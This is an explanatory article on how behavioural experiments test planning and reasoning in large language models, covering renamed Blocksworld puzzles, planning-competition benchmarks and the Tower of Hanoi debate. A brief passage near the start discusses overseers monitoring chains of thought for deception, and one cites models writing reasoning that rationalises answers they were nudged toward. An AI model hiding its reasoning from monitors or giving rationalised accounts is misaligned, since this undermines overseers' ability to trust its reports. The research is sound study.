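# Testing planning and reasoning in large language models by experiments on their behaviour

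## What counts as planning, and how behaviour can be evidence of it

In behavioural experiments on planning and reasoning, researchers use a large language model's outputs to infer what it computes. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network trained largely to predict how text continues. The experimenter chooses how the question is presented, how much the model may write before it answers and sometimes what it was trained on, and then scores the answers. Psychologists have long studied infants and animals in much the same way, because neither can explain how they made a choice. Interpretability, a neighbouring field, examines a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Behavioural tests do not require access to these, which is useful because the companies that build the strongest models mostly keep the networks private.

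The results bear on how people supervise these systems. Overseers can check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception or harmful intent. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) point out in *The Depth Ceiling* that this monitoring depends on models being unable to do the same reasoning effectively without writing it down.

### Tokens, forward passes and written reasoning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. One run of the network, from the input to these probabilities, is called a forward pass. The surrounding software picks a token (either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes.

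Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms the information at each position. A layer can process all positions at once, but it needs the output of the layer below. The number of layers, which is the same for easy and hard questions, therefore limits how many steps can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before.

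Suppose a question describes a ball under one of five cups and a long list of reshufflings, and asks where the ball ends up. A model that must answer immediately has to do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. Writing an intermediate result, such as "the ball is now under cup 3", lets the model use that result as input to a new pass through all its layers. Reasoning that a model writes out as text before its answer is called a chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likens each intermediate token to "a kind of recurrent state", a memory passed from one step to the next.

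Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved theorems that make this idea precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers directly can compute only functions in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. With T intermediate tokens, some transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of T gates can. They also trained transformers on four problems. Addition modulo a fixed number splits easily into parallel parts, and a single layer was enough for sums modulo 2. Composing permutations (the cups), repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit are harder to split. On these problems, models without a chain of thought needed great depth or failed altogether, while even shallow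 models succeeded with one.

These theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether training ever arrives at such a setting, and how many steps a particular model with dozens of layers can manage on a short question.

An instruction as simple as "let's think step by step" can get a model to write a chain of thought. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long one before answering. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes the usual method. Developers first train the model on selected examples of written reasoning, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers on problems that a program can check. A reasoning trace is the text of one particular chain of thought. Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that happens in the model's activations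 without being written out.

### Three things that people call planning

In automated planning, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, with each action legal at the point where it is taken. A program can check that a plan meets this definition, but the check doesn't show how the model produced the plan. A model that had memorised the solution to every puzzle in the test would pass every check.

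People also say that a model plans when it writes out deliberation about possible futures ("if I move the red block first, the blue one is stuck"). Such text may not show how the model reached its choice, because the model may have made the choice before writing the deliberation. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote chains of thought that rationalised those answers. The paper calls planning explicit when the model outputs the representations that make up the plan, and implicit when those representations are hidden activations.

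In latent planning, the hidden kind, an internal representation of a later goal or word shapes what the model produces before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes *an* rather than *a* because it already represents the later word *accountant*.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. A model can write pages of sensible deliberation and finish with an illegal move, and a model that prepares a rhyme several words ahead may do badly on block-stacking problems.

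Claims about planning also differ in degree, and Pochinkov proposes several axes for distinguishing them. Horizon is how far ahead the model represents the future, such as to the next word, the end of the line or the end of the document. Specificity is how precisely it represents that future, from a vague theme to an exact word or move. A third axis is the number of options under consideration, and a fourth is dependence, the extent to which later steps constrain earlier ones. A rhyme has a horizon of one line and a very specific goal, but little dependence, since many different phrases lead to the same last word. In a maze with one exit, each step depends on all those after it. Lookahead depth is the number of steps a solver must work out to get the present one right. A model's position on these axes is not fixed. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, 2026) reports that the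 effective horizon varies with the task, and that models keep some information about correct continuations that they end up not using.

### What the experimenter controls

The strictest experiments use small networks trained from scratch, so the researcher knows every example in the training data. Nobody outside the company knows what a commercial model was trained on, so the next best option is to invent facts or puzzles that cannot have been in its training data.

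The training signal also affects what a model's success shows. Final-answer supervision rewards or corrects only the answer, so any intermediate steps must develop without guidance. Trace supervision also trains the model on written intermediate steps. Success under trace supervision shows that the model can carry out a procedure it was taught. Success under final-answer supervision also shows that training can produce a workable procedure without being given one.

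The experimenter can also change the wording of the task by presenting the same problem with unfamiliar names, in a different order, or with a different answer format. Finally, the experimenter can control how much the model writes before answering, by demanding the answer as the first token, capping the length of the reasoning trace, or leaving it open. Xu and colleagues set the "reasoning effort" to none for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that normally reasons at length, so that it had to answer without a hidden trace.

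Researchers can also give a model a task in several ways. Zero-shot prompting gives it only instructions and the question. Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples to the prompt without changing the network's weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its weights. A high score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether the model already had the ability or gained it from the extra training.

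### From a score to a computation

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for answering sums by tapping his hoof. An official investigation declared the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. A horse that could do arithmetic would still have answered correctly under those conditions. Hans was reading small changes of expression that told him when to stop. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, presents Pfungst's study as an example of the control experiments that AI evaluations usually lack.

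Besides multi-step computation, the main explanations for a language model's correct answers are memory, shortcuts and guessing. Memory includes recalling a test question from the training data. It also includes what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which the model pieces an answer together from similar questions it has met. A shortcut reaches the right answer without the computation the test was meant to require. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a well-known case in which BERT, an early language model, had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied partly on the rule of answering yes if all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This rule often works, but it also implies that "the man bit the dog" follows from "the dog bit the man". *Dissociating language and thought in large language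 models* (2023) notes that scores achieved this way can drop to chance on test items where word overlap no longer helps.

The puzzle that Xu and colleagues used shows how a design can deal with each rival explanation in turn. Several branches of equal length run outward from a central node. The model gets a list of the links between nodes, then the centre and the far end of one branch, and must name the first node on the way there. The researchers gave the nodes random numbers, shuffled the links and removed any training graph that matched a test graph, so that the model could not rely on memory. They made the branches identical in shape to prevent shortcuts, so nothing near the centre marks the right one. They also left out branches only two nodes long, because the answer would then appear next to the target in the list of links and a model could copy it. The remaining explanation is guessing,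 which succeeds one time in k when there are k branches.

Then they lengthened the branches one node at a time. Comparing scores across lengths is more informative than any single score, because a model that guesses performs equally badly at every length. If a model solves three-node branches but not six-node ones, and still copes well with large graphs whose branches are short, the number of dependent steps explains the failure better than the amount of text does.

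Guessing also distorts comparisons between tests, because some are easier to guess than others. Chance-corrected accuracy removes the distortion:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c)

Here c is the chance rate, the accuracy expected from guessing. Perfect performance scores 1 and guessing scores 0. If a model is right 70% of the time with two branches, c is 0.5 and the corrected score is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. With ten branches, c is 0.1 and the same accuracy gives (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.67.

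In applying the formula, Xu and colleagues assume that a guesser picks among the nodes next to the centre. With five branches of three nodes each, there are 16 nodes including the centre, and a model that picked at random among all of them would be right 6.25% of the time, for a corrected score of about −0.17. A negative score can therefore mean that the model has not learned even the basics of the task. The correction also does not remove luck. A guesser gets 60 or more of 100 two-way questions right about 3% of the time, which is why Xu and colleagues count a score as above chance only at a significance level of one in 100,000.

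### Why failures and successes can both mislead

Cognitive scientists separate competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what a system does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers on language models almost always use the distinction to discount successes, though failures deserve the same suspicion. They describe a study of models' grasp of grammar by Hu and Frank. Hu and Frank asked models which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, and also compared the probabilities that the models assign to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so some of the failures came from having to judge a sentence rather than from ignorance of grammar.

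It is not always clear which of a task's demands are irrelevant to the ability being tested. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter puzzles (if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *pqrs* become?) with a scrambled alphabet. Humans did about as well as with the ordinary alphabet, but the models did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence against a general ability to draw analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues, whose earlier paper had reported that ability, replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did unreliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about whether counting is part of the ability being tested.

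A claim of hidden competence can excuse any failure, so it should be tested by removing the supposed obstacle and checking whether the score rises. On graphs where the model had to choose among ten branches of four nodes each, Xu and colleagues measured a corrected score of 0.12 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with instructions alone, and 0.07 with solved examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on 100 such graphs, it scored 0.98. Prompting alone would have led to the conclusion that the model could barely do the task.

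Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that must answer without first writing out its working to a student who fails a problem in her head but solves it with pen and paper. They are right to discount the model's failure in a test of whether it can solve the problem at all, but the failure should count in a test of what the model can compute without writing.

Success has a different weakness as evidence, because two mechanisms can produce the same answers. In the branching puzzle, a solver could start at the centre and follow all branches outward in parallel until one reaches the target, or it could start at the target and trace the single path back. Both methods find the right node every time. Accuracy alone shows that information from the far end of the branch influenced the choice, but not which method the solver used. One network may even use several methods. Millière and Rathkopf cite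 work on small transformers trained to do modular addition, in which more than one algorithm for the task ran side by side.

Errors give some evidence of which method a model used. A solver that traces back from the target and stops too early will name a node on the correct branch, whereas a guesser will mostly name nodes on wrong branches. To learn more, researchers have to look inside the network. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, can show that they contain a piece of information. Testing whether the model uses that information requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

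## Block-stacking and logistics problems with the names changed

Block-stacking puzzles are a standard example in artificial intelligence research, so a language model may solve a new one by adapting a plan from its training data. Researchers test for this by keeping the puzzle and changing its vocabulary, so that "pick up" becomes "attack". In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems but almost none of the reworded ones, and several groups concluded that language models could not plan. By 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many reworded problems as ordinary ones, on much larger puzzles.

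### How a program checks a plan

Researchers in automated planning describe a problem as lists of facts and actions, usually in a notation called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). The initial state lists every fact that is true at the start. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The goal lists the facts that must be true at the end.

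In Blocksworld, the best-known example, a hand moves blocks one at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. There are four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table; x is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x | all three preconditions |
| Put down x | the hand holds x | x is on the table; x is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
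| Stack x on y | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | both preconditions |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; y is clear | all three preconditions |

Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false. The action is legal in a state s if s contains everything in pre(a), and the next state is then

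s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

that is, the old facts without the deleted ones, plus the added ones.

A validator is a program that applies this rule to a proposed plan. Starting from the initial state, it checks each action's preconditions and works out the state that follows. It rejects the plan if any precondition is unmet or if the final state lacks part of the goal. VAL, the standard validator, also reports which step failed and why. A validator accepts any legal plan that reaches the goal, because it does not compare the plan with a reference solution.

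Suppose block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

A solver that started with the first half of the goal would put C on the table and then stack A on B. The validator would reject its next action, picking up B, because B is no longer clear. To avoid this, the solver has to move B before A.

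### The same problem in other words

Researchers call the disguised version Mystery Blocksworld. In it, picking up a block is called *attack*, putting one down *succumb*, stacking *overcome* and unstacking *feast*. A block that sits on another *craves* it. "Planet" means that a block is on the table, "province" that a block is clear and "harmony" that the hand is empty. The goal above becomes "object A craves object B and object B craves object C", and the solution begins "feast object C from object A, succumb object C, attack object B". The prompt still states all the rules, including that attacking an object requires province, planet and harmony.

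Changing the names makes no difference to a symbolic planner, a program that searches through possible states by applying formal rules to symbols, without information about what the symbols mean. If each name has its own replacement, an action is legal in the disguised problem whenever its counterpart is legal in the original, and it leads to the corresponding state. Any valid plan therefore translates word for word into a valid plan of the same length. Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not rely on knowledge of particular puzzles.

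The ordinary names connect the puzzle with text about blocks, tables and hands in a language model's training data. If the model plans from the stated rules alone, it should do equally well when those names are replaced with unrelated ones.

### PlanBench and the claim that language models cannot plan

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a test suite for planning. A generator makes random problems, and templates turn them into English. After the model replies, the software converts its plan back into PDDL so that a validator can check it. The main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, whose solutions take between 2 and 16 steps. A second domain, Logistics, involves moving packages by truck within cities and by plane between them. Both domains also have versions that replace the names with misleading words or random strings.

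In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the rules, one solved example and a new problem. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems (34.3%), but only 26 (4.3%) when misleading words replaced the original names and 12 (2%) when random strings did. Without the solved example, it solved 210, 1 and 0. Asking GPT-4 to write out the state of the blocks before and after each action raised its score with misleading words only to 9%.

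An earlier paper with the same main title, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), describes a typical failure by GPT-3. Object A was on B and D was on C, and the goal was to get C onto A. GPT-3's first action was to attack A, which was illegal because A was not on the table. It later tried to feast C from A, although C had never been on A.

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes were "likely connected to pattern matching rather than reasoning", since reasoning should still work when the names change. They also gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each, and 39 (78%) solved it. This human baseline did not include renamed problems, so it does not show how much changing the names would lower people's success rate.

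Other results from the same period support their conclusion. Any method of constructing plans depends on predicting the effects of actions, but in PlanBench's own tests, GPT-4 correctly predicted the state that a legal sequence of actions would produce from a given state in only 191 of 600 cases. The 2023 study also returned VAL's error reports to GPT-4, for up to 15 rounds, on problems it had first got wrong. With this feedback, GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems, but only 5 of 50 disguised ones.

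*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate them back into ordinary Blocksworld, which suggests that unfamiliar words were not the only obstacle. Newer models without long reasoning also did much worse on the disguised problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems and 0.8% of the disguised ones, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% and 0%. Kambhampati's group described such models as "approximate retrievers".

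The same paper reported the first results for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. The random-string problems also used PDDL instead of English, so the further drop may partly reflect the format. GPT-4 had solved only about half as many ordinary problems in PDDL as in English when given no solved example. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) added Logistics problems in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, and o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary ones and 52% of the disguised ones. The group now described o1 as an "approximate reasoner".

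Even with ordinary names, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps. The researchers also made 100 problems with ordinary names impossible by adding a condition to the goal. The model recognised 27 of these as impossible, but for 54 it wrote out a full plan, which had to be wrong. When the names were random, it also declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible.

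### What a drop after renaming can show

Success on renamed problems is evidence that a model does not depend on familiar names, but failure has several possible explanations. The model may have been retrieving plans from memory all along. It may construct plans but use the names as a guide, as a person reading "unstack" knows that one block must be on another. Or it may choose the right action and then miscopy an unfamiliar name.

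In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed increasing fractions of the predicates, the terms that describe states, without changing the problems themselves. A language model's rate of valid plans on Blocksworld fell from 67.5% with the original predicates to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The model attempted a plan every time, and the additional failures came from malformed or illegal actions. A malformed action may be only a mistake in handling symbols, but an illegal one suggests that the model had lost track of the state or the rules.

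The names contributed to this model's performance, but it kept well over half of its successes without them, which is hard to explain if it was only matching familiar wording. The size of the drop matters because a drop alone cannot show whether a model retrieves plans or constructs them with some help from the names.

### Eight domains from a planning competition

PlanBench's problems are small, and the tests of o1-preview suggest that good scores on them may not carry over to larger ones. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used a much harder set. Their revised version of May 2026 covers eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Besides Blocksworld, these are:

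- Childsnack: making and serving sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies
- Floortile: directing robots that paint patterns on a floor
- Miconic: taking lift passengers to their floors
- Rovers: coordinating planetary vehicles that collect samples and send data
- Sokoban: pushing boxes to marked squares on a grid
- Spanner: collecting spanners and tightening nuts with them
- Transport: delivering packages with a fleet of vehicles

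The researchers generated 45 new tasks in each domain, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen them in training. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and classical planners find plans of more than 1,000 steps for some of them. These figures describe the test set, not the largest task a language model solved. Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan.

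For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA, a common baseline in earlier studies, solved 204 tasks. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245.

The researchers then replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the tasks solved with ordinary names and then with random ones. The planner's scores are the same in both conditions.

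| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
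| Spanner | 30 | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 → 231 | 205 → 152 | 157 → 93 |

With the names changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer tasks, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 41% fewer. Gemini's score on Transport rose, which suggests that differences of a few tasks are partly luck when each model gets one attempt.

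The change is recent. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks in either condition, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random ones. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's much higher scores probably come from its training on problems that require reasoning. The newer models are all reasoning models, so these results do not measure what they could plan in a single forward pass.

Gemini's lead over the planners is less secure than it looks from the totals. The planners have different strengths. For example, DecStar solved 38 Spanner tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 30, and LAMA solved 34 Rovers tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 31. The best planner scores in each domain add up to 253, so running all three planners on every task would solve at least that many. Gemini was far behind on Rovers and ahead on Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions many times, so a different choice of domains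 could have reversed the ranking.

### Whether Gemini saw through the disguise

A model could also pass the renaming test by recognising the puzzle. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces and found that it often identified the domain, for instance from rules that described boxes pushed around a grid. It did this consistently for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. It could then use strategies from its training data, even though the particular task was new. In Blocksworld it often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom.

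In its traces, Gemini never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If its success depended on recognising the domain, random names should have hurt it much more on these four than on the domains it did recognise. But the number of tasks it solved fell by 7 in both groups, from 141 to 134 on these four and from 104 to 97 on the others. Recognition therefore explains little of its success with random names.

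The comparison depends on the traces being complete, but Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Google's public interface returns only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. Gemini may have identified Miconic as a lift problem in reasoning omitted from the summary, or used a familiar strategy without naming the domain.

The results for the other two models fit the idea that recognition helps. On the four domains Gemini recognised, GPT-5 lost 41% of its successes when the names changed and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76%. On the other four, they lost 17% and 24%. Perhaps these two models rely on known strategies for the famous puzzles and, unlike Gemini, cannot find those strategies without the original names. The difference between the two groups of domains could also have another cause, such as the kind of reasoning each domain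 requires.

The four unrecognised domains still give good evidence that Gemini can work out a procedure from rules written in meaningless symbols and apply it correctly over many steps. They give weaker evidence that it can search among competing options. A task in Childsnack or Spanner may need a long plan but little lookahead, because repeating one short routine solves most of it.

Gemini also wrote much longer reasoning traces for disguised problems, and some reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. This limit may therefore have caused some of its remaining failures.

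### Newer models on PlanBench

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two newer models on samples of PlanBench problems. On Mystery Blocksworld, Google's Gemini-3-flash scored 97.0% without help, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 33.3%. On Logistics with misleading names, Gemini-3-flash scored 97.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 7.3%.

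GPT-5.4's scores are a doubtful measure of its planning ability. It averaged about 28% over four PlanBench domains, whereas GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the same family, averaged 76.6%. The scoring method may be partly responsible. The researchers had GPT-5-mini judge whether each plan corresponded to a reference solution, and when it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers again, the scores varied by up to 10 points on the PlanBench domains. A judge may also reject a valid plan because it differs from the reference. In a PlanBench example of such a plan, GPT-4 took six steps to solve a four-step problem because it moved a block unnecessarily, and the validator correctly accepted the plan.

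GPT-5.4 and a classical planner together scored 100% on the Mystery Blocksworld problems. The model only translated the problems into PDDL and corrected its translation, and the planner did the search. The model could therefore represent the disguised rules accurately, whatever caused its low score when it worked unaided.

### Cost, guarantees and shortest plans

The main practical objection to planning with a language model is that it takes far more computing resources and money than using a classical planner. Corrêa and colleagues ran the classical planners on a single processor core, where they usually solved a task within seconds or not at all. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. In the 2024 tests, o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, while the planner Fast Downward solved all of them on a personal computer in a fraction of a second each. These differences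 matter a lot when choosing a tool, but they are not evidence about whether the model planned.

Language models also give no guarantee that a plan is valid. A system can check every plan with a validator before using it and discard the invalid ones, but a validator cannot supply a plan when the model fails to find one. The model's failure does not show that no plan exists. A classical planner that searches exhaustively can prove that a problem has no solution, if it has enough time and memory.

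Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest is usually much harder, and they say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on a special kind of Blocksworld problem in which the length of the shortest plan is easy to calculate. Each tower contains at most one of the blocks needed for the goal, and the block that will form the base of the goal tower is already on the table. The shortest plan then has

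2 × (number of blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

actions. Each covering block takes two actions to move to the table, and each goal block except the base takes two to move into place. With three goal blocks under two, zero and three others, the minimum is 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14.

In one series of tests, the number of goal blocks rose from 4 to 220. LAMA began to fail or produce increasingly long plans at around 25 goal blocks. A second planner, which always finds a shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the problems. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. But the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues.

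The researchers also rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or tables. The towers became branches from a central node, as in the puzzle that Xu and colleagues used. In this form Gemini began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently beyond 150. Below that it still found some shortest plans, so familiar words were not essential here either.

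In the main series, Gemini produced a valid plan for about 58% of the problems and a shortest plan for only 21%, so most of its valid plans were longer than necessary. The paper's totals are less impressive than its summary, which describes Gemini as following the theoretical minimum with "near-perfect precision".

Gemini's successful runs used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model works through the problem step by step in its reasoning trace. However, a model that only drafted the plan in the trace and then copied it out would also use more tokens on longer plans, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the model repeatedly applies a pattern.

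These problems can be solved with a simple recipe of uncovering each goal block in turn and moving it into place. A general planner isn't given this recipe and must search for a plan among an enormous number of possibilities. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, the recipe no longer gave the shortest plan, because moving the blocks in a different order took fewer steps. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share with a shortest plan fell to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long.

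## Puzzles that grow longer: separating failure to plan from failure to carry out a plan

A difficulty curve shows how a model's accuracy changes as a puzzle gets larger under fixed rules. If accuracy suddenly falls to zero at a certain size, the model may have reached the limit of its ability to plan, or it may have had a correct plan and made a slip while carrying it out, which is more likely in longer solutions. In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published difficulty curves for several reasoning models and argued that the collapse reveals a fundamental limit on reasoning. Critics replied that the experiments mostly measured slips and output limits, and that some of the puzzles were impossible to solve.

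### How small errors add up in the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. To free the largest disk, the solver has to move the n − 1 disks above it to the spare peg. The solver then moves the largest disk and rebuilds the rest of the stack on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

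M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

and therefore M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

The solution is long but needs almost no search. The smallest disk moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. On the turns in between, there is only one legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Someone who knows this rule can solve a puzzle of any size, provided they keep track of the disks.

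Suppose a solver knows the rule but gets each move right only with probability p, independently of the other moves, and never corrects a mistake. The probability of a perfect solution is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
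| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and so roughly squares the success rate. If a solver gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its success rate falls from 77% at eight disks to 2% at twelve, even though its method is equally good at both sizes.

### The Apple experiments

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles:

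- Checker Jumping: n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one gap between the colours, and must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.
- Blocks World: a version of the block-stacking puzzle in which the solver merges two stacks into one, in a set order.

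The researchers compared models that reason at length with closely related models that do not: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for Claude and the DeepSeek models. A simulator replayed the moves, and any illegal move made the solution a failure.

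The curves had three regions. On small puzzles the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models did better, even when the researchers let the standard models use the same total number of tokens over repeated attempts. On large puzzles both kinds of model scored zero. The reasoning models began to fail on the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks.

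The reasoning traces grew longer with the size of the puzzle at first, then became shorter near the point of collapse, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. The decline was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted it as a limit on how far these models can extend their reasoning as problems get harder.

The researchers then added an algorithm to the prompt, so that the models supposedly only had to follow it. On the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. If the models had been failing to find a strategy, the algorithm should have raised their scores.

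The standard recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is so widely published that the models had probably learned it in training, which would make supplying it redundant. The researchers included Checker Jumping to answer this objection, but the algorithm they supplied for it is a generic search that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that followed it would still have had to do all the searching. The Tower of Hanoi results therefore suggest that the models failed to carry out a plan, while the Checker Jumping results could reflect a failure of either planning or execution.

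### Which objections held up

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its clearest point is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the original experiments included such cases and counted them as failures. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases and replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

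Lawsen also argued that long solutions run into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a list for 12 disks fits into 64,000 tokens and a list for 13 does not. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the limit does not explain a collapse at eight or nine, where the move list needs only about 2,500 to 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this gap and suggested that models stop early, citing an output that ended with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early could explain some of the shorter reasoning traces. It does not explain wrong moves near the beginning of a solution, and with ten disks the first wrong move typically came around move 100.

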